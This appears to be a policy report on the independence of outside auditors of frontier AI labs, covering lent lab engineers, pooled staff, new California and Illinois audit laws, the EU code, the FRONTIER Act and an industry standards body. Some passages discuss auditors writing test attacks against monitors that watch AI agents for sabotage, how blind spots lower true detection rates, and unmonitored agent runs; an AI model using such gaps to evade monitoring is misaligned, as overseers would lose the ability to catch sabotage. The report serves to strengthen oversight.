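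A cap on donated staff time should not count every hour that a developer's staff spend on an audit, because a verifier could then stay under it by asking fewer questions. The cap should cover work that the verifier would otherwise have done or bought itself, such as writing test attacks. It could leave out time spent answering questions and handing over records, although the verifier should still disclose it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for their work on the assessment. METR can accurately say that it takes no money from these companies, and readers also learn that their employees helped.

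An annual percentage can also hide dependence within a single audit. The four engineers might be a small share of a large verifier's staff, but if they all joined a project with four of the verifier's own employees, the developer would be supplying half the team. A verifier could set a separate limit for each project and measure it in hours to avoid arguments about how to value an engineer's time.

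### A common pool of people

In principle, a common pool could include staff as well as money. Suppose four developers each lend five engineers to an independent body, which assigns them to assess companies other than their employer. The monitor engineer would write attacks against another company's monitor. They would have no past decisions to defend and no shares in the company under review, and the manager who decides their next promotion would have no product at stake in the audit.

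The independent body would have to avoid pairs of companies that assess each other, because each would have a reason to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. If four companies each send one team and receive one, and the assignments are random, such pairs will appear a third of the time. The body could prevent this with a loop in which A's staff assess B, B's assess C, C's assess D and D's assess A. It would also need the right to reject staff, since companies might offer whoever they could most easily spare.

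Confidentiality is a harder problem. An engineer from a competitor would see how another lab trains and monitors its models, then go back to work on a rival product. Even if a promise of secrecy kept the engineer from copying documents, they would still know which approaches had failed. Competition law might also be an obstacle, because rivals can get into trouble for sharing sensitive information such as costs or release plans. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help with antitrust concerns about a shared fund. This works less well for donated staff, because an administrator can keep each company's payments confidential but can't make engineers forget what they saw at another lab.

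The safest tasks for pooled staff are probably those that don't require access to a competitor's secrets. Pooled staff could write test attacks from a general description of what a monitor is supposed to catch, and the verifier's own staff could run them and see the results. The attacks would be somewhat less realistic because their writers wouldn't know the system's weak points, but real attackers may not know them either.

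Engineers sent to review a company other than their employer still share the interests of the whole industry. If all four developers leave short agent runs unmonitored to save money, an engineer from any of them may see that as normal. None of the companies would welcome a standard that forced them all to spend more. An engineer may also hope to work for the company under review one day, since there are only a few frontier labs. An industry-funded standards body raises the same concern about shared interests. For a pool of staff, having people from outside the industry set the pass marks and write the conclusions would partly address the problem.

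Money has fewer of these drawbacks. One company's contribution of $10 million to $50 million would pay for 20 to 100 engineers at $500,000 a year each. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, so this would be a large addition. But money can't quickly create more experts, and many of the existing ones have shares and careers at the labs. In the meantime, engineers could take unpaid leave from a lab during an audit while the pool paid their salaries, though most of them would still own shares in the lab and expect to return.

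Neither kind of pool would replace the logs engineer in the hypothetical case, because a competitor's engineer wouldn't know that another company's database omits 800 agent runs. Pooled staff could still help the verifier check the logs engineer's work.

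## What new laws and the planned industry standards body require

Funding caps and common funds work only if verifiers and developers choose to adopt them. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws requiring auditors to be independent, and a bill in Congress would do the same nationally. None of the provisions below mentions staff on loan, so whether a developer's engineer could lawfully work on an audit depends on the meaning of general terms such as "independent", "employment" and "financial interest". The state laws are too new for courts to have settled what these terms mean, so the readings here are inferences from the wording.

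### The auditors due by 31 December

The first auditors will start work before any of the new state rules takes effect. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December. According to Stan, each company has agreed that by the end of the year it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

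The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. The commitments Stan lists also include no test of an auditor's independence and don't require the auditor's findings to be published. A developer could lend its auditor ten engineers and still keep its promise. Each company also seems free to decide what counts as an external auditor. OpenAI already counts its four embedded assessments towards the accord, including Transluce's unpaid six-week pilot.

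The short deadline makes staff loans more tempting. A verifier that signs a contract in late December can't recruit and train people by January, but the developer has engineers who could start within days. For at least the next year, any limits on what those engineers do will have to come from the contract.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

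One of them, SB 813, sets up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. The agency must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest, has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. The company can pay for the assessment at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

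"Operational dependence" is the phrase most likely to cover donated staff. A verifier with 30 employees that borrows one engineer for a month doesn't depend on the developer in any ordinary sense, but the verifier in the hypothetical case arguably does. Its two borrowed engineers supply 29% of the team's hours, and one of them is the only person who knows the company's databases. The agency could remove the doubt by specifying how much borrowed labour counts as dependence.

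Designated organisations must report each year on changes to their governance policies and to any funding sources that could affect their independence. Free labour isn't obviously a source of funding, so a verifier might leave it out, as it might under a cap on cash. The agency could fix this too by asking about in-kind contributions in the application.

Audits are voluntary under SB 813, but developers have a reason to want one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that the system was audited under a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

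AB 1405, the companion law, has much more to say about individual auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes four rules that matter for donated staff:

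- An auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It can't evaluate a system that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
- It can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.
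- People conducting the audit can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they work on it.

The 12-month rule would exclude the monitor engineer, who helped to build the system under review. It probably also applies to the logs engineer if that engineer maintains the databases that feed the monitor. If the logs engineer only knows how to query them, the 12-month rule may not apply, but the general rule on employment relationships would still be an obstacle, since the audited company pays the engineer's salary. A verifier seems to have only a weak argument that the general rule covers its own relationships as an organisation and not those of a person it borrows, because that reading would let any auditor avoid the rule by borrowing its whole team.

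These rules cover people who conduct or perform the audit. They would not cover an engineer who stays at the developer and exports records on request. AB 1405 would therefore work much like the British ban on direct assistance, which lets company staff supply evidence. The auditor would have to describe any material gaps in that evidence in its report.

The ban on job talks closes the gap in AEF-1 that METR's assessment of Anthropic exposed, though that assessment probably wouldn't count as a covered audit because it didn't check compliance with state law. Legislators dropped a rule from an earlier version of the bill that would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. An evaluator can therefore open negotiations the day after signing the report, and may well have been thinking about doing so for weeks.

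The law has a separate rule for licensed accountants, whom it treats as meeting its independence standards if they follow their own profession's rules, including those of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The US standard for audits of public companies lets a client's internal auditors help the outside auditor under supervision. If the institute's standards that apply to AI audits are equally permissive, a Big Four firm could lawfully use a developer's internal audit staff in an AI audit, while METR could not.

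An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. The law also forbids auditors from retaliating against employees who report violations. This rule gives little protection to an engineer on loan from a developer, who has more reason to fear retaliation from the developer than from the auditor.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer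 has published an adequate safety framework and complied with it. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. Read literally, this doesn't exclude the monitor engineer, because the shares in the developer belong to the engineer and not to the auditing organisation. But the law also calls for an "independent audit", and the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. An auditor with the developer's engineer on its team would have to explain how it met those standards.

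The audit report would also have to list the engineer who wrote the test attacks. Under the engrossed bill for Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the report must list the personnel involved in the audit and any conflicts of interest they have. Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed Act confirms that the report must cover conflicts. "Personnel involved in the audit" is broader than "evaluation staff", the term in AEF-1's checklist, and it would be hard to argue that the engineer wasn't involved. Readers would learn how many hours the engineer worked and which findings that work affected only if the auditor volunteered the information.

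The developer publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it and can redact trade secrets and security information. The engrossed bill also lets the developer forbid auditors to copy materials or take notes, and require them to read everything on its premises. These precautions against leaks are understandable, but they could make auditors rely more on company staff. An auditor who can't take away a copy of the logs has less chance to notice that something is missing and more reason to accept a company engineer's explanation of what they contain.

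### Europe's code and the bill in Congress

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers that don't sign it can show compliance in another way. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. In a statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

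Charnock and colleagues quote the rule on external evaluators in Appendix 3.5, which requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A team could hardly be called external if the developer's own engineer chose its tests. Help from engineers who stay outside the team is different. A draft of the Code called for developers to give evaluators engineering support on request, which amounts to donating staff time.

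According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption makes it risky to read "independent" strictly. If regulators disqualify every verifier that has borrowed an engineer from a lab, more developers may be able to say truthfully that they could not find a qualified evaluator, and the public would then get no outside evaluation. It would be better to let the verifier proceed, with its own staff making the judgements and the engineer's role on record.

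The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would be stricter, but it was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million would need a yearly audit, with a ban on financial interests like the one in Illinois. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment.

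The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a verifier seeking a licence to demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This test is wider than independence from the company under review. It would probably rule out a seconded engineer from any AI company, including a competitor, and so might also rule out a shared pool of lab staff. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, which would have to cover verifiers' funding sources and require verifiers to audit their own personnel and leadership for independence. Those rules would determine how strict the test was in practice, including whether a verifier whose founders all came from labs could pass.

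The bill would also give verifiers a reason to resist a developer's arguments. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified lacked acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A verifier that let the monitor engineer persuade it to drop 40 valid test attacks would risk its business. The drawback is that verifiers might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

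The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that verifiers could subcontract specialised work but would stay fully responsible for it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. No state verification law or voluntary standard described here has a comparable outside check on the verifiers as a group.

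The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and Trahan's office names SB 315 as one of the bill's targets. California's two laws might partly survive because they mostly regulate auditors. Illinois's rule that the report must list the auditors' conflicts could end before anyone uses it.

### A standards body paid for by the labs

Developers have proposed a different approach, in which the industry funds a body that sets the tests. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, described one version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. His proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates US brokerage firms under SEC supervision.

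The federal government would oversee the new body. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, though Hassabis doesn't say they would hold a majority. The body would need a lot of money, probably mostly from industry, to attract excellent technical staff and pay for computing. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.

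By September the plan had changed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies planned to set up their own body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Reports don't describe what it could do to a company that ignored it.

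Certification would give the labs influence over verifiers as well as tests. If the authority required auditors to have recent experience inside a frontier lab, most of those who qualified would be current or former lab employees. An auditor that had criticised one of the founding companies might also worry that its certificate would not be renewed.

Neither plan explains where the technical staff would come from. Hassabis would have the body work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. These have expertise in areas like nuclear and biological weapons, but fewer people who know how a frontier lab trains and monitors its models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two of its fellows and a Brookings scholar, predicts that qualified testers will be the scarcest resource. The body could hire them away from the labs with good salaries,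 which would at least end their dependence on a lab manager. But borrowing staff from the labs would be the fastest way to fill the gaps while it recruited.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, are more optimistic about the supply of talent. They argue that METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that what is missing is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. They support the FRONTIER Act for this reason and want verifiers to sit outside any industry-run body. Freedman has a stake in this model. He runs Fathom, and *SB 813* (2026), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, names Fathom as the bill's source. The two views of the talent supply are compatible if the existing organisations have the right skills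 but too few people, which most of the evidence suggests.

### Who writes the first tests

Hassabis expects the body to develop its first evaluations "in consultation with Frontier Labs". Consultation could range from answering questions about file formats to drafting the tests. If the labs' staff draft the tests, that is self-review. Like the monitor engineer, they would bring their employers' blind spots to the tests and know the tests in advance.

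As a remedy, Hassabis proposes that the body eventually build its own held-out tests, independently of the labs, which would never see them. This deals well with labs knowing the tests in advance. If a model scores 95% on the tests lab staff helped write and 70% on held-out tests of the same abilities, the gap suggests that training fitted the model to the known tests.

Held-out tests deal less well with blind spots. Suppose the labs' engineers help the body list the main ways an AI agent could sabotage its developer, and the list omits some that account for 20% of real attempts. Independent writers then produce 300 secret attacks, all based on the list, and a monitor catches 95% of them. If it catches only half of the attempts that the list omits, its true detection rate is 86%. Keeping the 300 attacks secret would not reveal this, because the labs' engineers had already influenced which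 kinds of sabotage were tested. The body would need people with no ties to the labs to draw up their own list before seeing the engineers' version.

The plan also gives no date for "eventually". By then, companies would have built their procedures around the tests that lab staff helped to write, and replacing those tests would cost money that mostly comes from the same companies. The share of certification work delegated to Boeing on the 737 MAX grew over time, whereas this plan relies on the labs' share shrinking. A founding rule could make that more likely, for example by requiring independent authors to write half of the tests within a year and all of them within two. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about once a quarter at first, which would give plenty of opportunities to replace the old ones.

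California has adopted a milder form of consultation. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups on its standards, and these must include safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". Competitors have a reason to object if one company proposes a criterion that suits its own systems, but much less reason if the criterion is easy for all of them to meet. The engineers only advise, however, and a public agency makes the final decision and reports the groups' findings to the legislature.

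### Whether FINRA is a good model

The case for copying FINRA is mostly practical. AI companies can afford salaries that a government agency can't match, and the people who understand the systems could update the tests faster than a legislature could. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem if its founders design it well.

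The paper's main concern is independence. It compares industry funding with the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose debt they rated, a system that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is imperfect because a company that disliked one agency's rating could try another, whereas a single standards body would have no rival to lose business to. However, the labs could still threaten to leave a voluntary body, and the auditors it certified would compete for the labs' business just as the rating agencies competed for clients.

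FINRA has two protections that the AI plans lack or leave vague. Its public governors must outnumber those from the industry, and it answers to the SEC. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a concern that the public members' own conflicts can shift over time. The three labs' plan, as reported, would copy the industry's role in FINRA but leave out oversight by a regulator, which is much of the reason to trust FINRA. Bill Gates was among those who said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan.

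A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would divide the work by who pays for it. Only neutral money would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", with "no dollar generated by an AI company" influencing it. Industry money would pay for shared testing tools that any evaluator could use. The same division would suit donated labour. A lab's engineers could fix bugs in the testing software, where outsiders can check the code, but they wouldn't help set the pass mark. Neutral money would be harder to find on the scale Hassabis has in mind, though writing definitions costs far less than running large tests.

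### Company staff inside federal agencies

Government testers could also borrow lab employees, but for decades US law has restricted who can pay them. Section 209 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch employees to accept a salary or salary supplement from a private source for their government work, and for a company to pay it. If an engineer earns $500,000 at a lab and takes a $190,000 job at a federal testing office, the lab can't make up the difference.

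The law has several exceptions. It doesn't apply to people who serve the government without pay, or to "special government employees", whom an agency takes on for no more than 130 days in a year. Under either arrangement, a lab could keep paying an engineer who spent four months at an agency. Federal employees can also stay in a former employer's genuine pension, profit-sharing or stock plan. Congress has also authorised exchange programmes in which a company keeps paying someone it lends to the government. These include one at the Defense Department and one for information technology staff, though the original authority for new assignments under the information technology programme ran out in 2007.

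Even if an engineer on loan to a federal agency may keep their lab salary, 18 U.S.C. § 208 limits what they can work on. It bars federal employees, including special government employees, from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. An OpenAI engineer on a four-month stint could help an agency test another company's model only if the result wouldn't affect OpenAI's finances, which is doubtful when the two compete, and would need a waiver to test OpenAI's own model. Officials can grant waivers, for instance when they judge the interest too small to affect the person's work, but that would be hard to justify for a frontier lab employee with a large shareholding.

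This combination is more useful to private verifiers than a ban on outside pay alone would be. It allows a borrowed expert to have another employer but keeps the expert out of decisions in which that employer has a stake, and it makes an identifiable official responsible for any exception.

These laws would not cover most of the places where AI lab staff might work. METR and Apollo Research are not federal agencies, and neither is a standards body set up by the AI labs. Contractors run nearly all of the national laboratories that Hassabis wants to involve, so most of the scientists there aren't federal employees. An engineer who moved from an AI lab to one of these organisations on full pay would instead be subject to that organisation's rules and contracts.

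### How each rule treats a seconded engineer

The table assumes that the engineer works for the developer under review, keeps that salary and joins the verifier's team.

| Rule | Status | Effect on the engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Left open |
| California's SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Left open, unless the verifier depends on the engineer |
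| California's AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 | Barred if the engineer worked on the subject of the audit in the past year, and probably barred otherwise |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | Disclosure of conflicts required; no explicit bar |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Probably barred from the evaluation team, though staff can support it |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Probably barred, as would be a competitor's engineer |
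| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Left open; labs would advise on the first tests |
| The three labs' authority | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Left open |
| Sections 208 and 209, for federal testers | In force | Private pay allowed in some cases; work on the employer's own model barred without a waiver |
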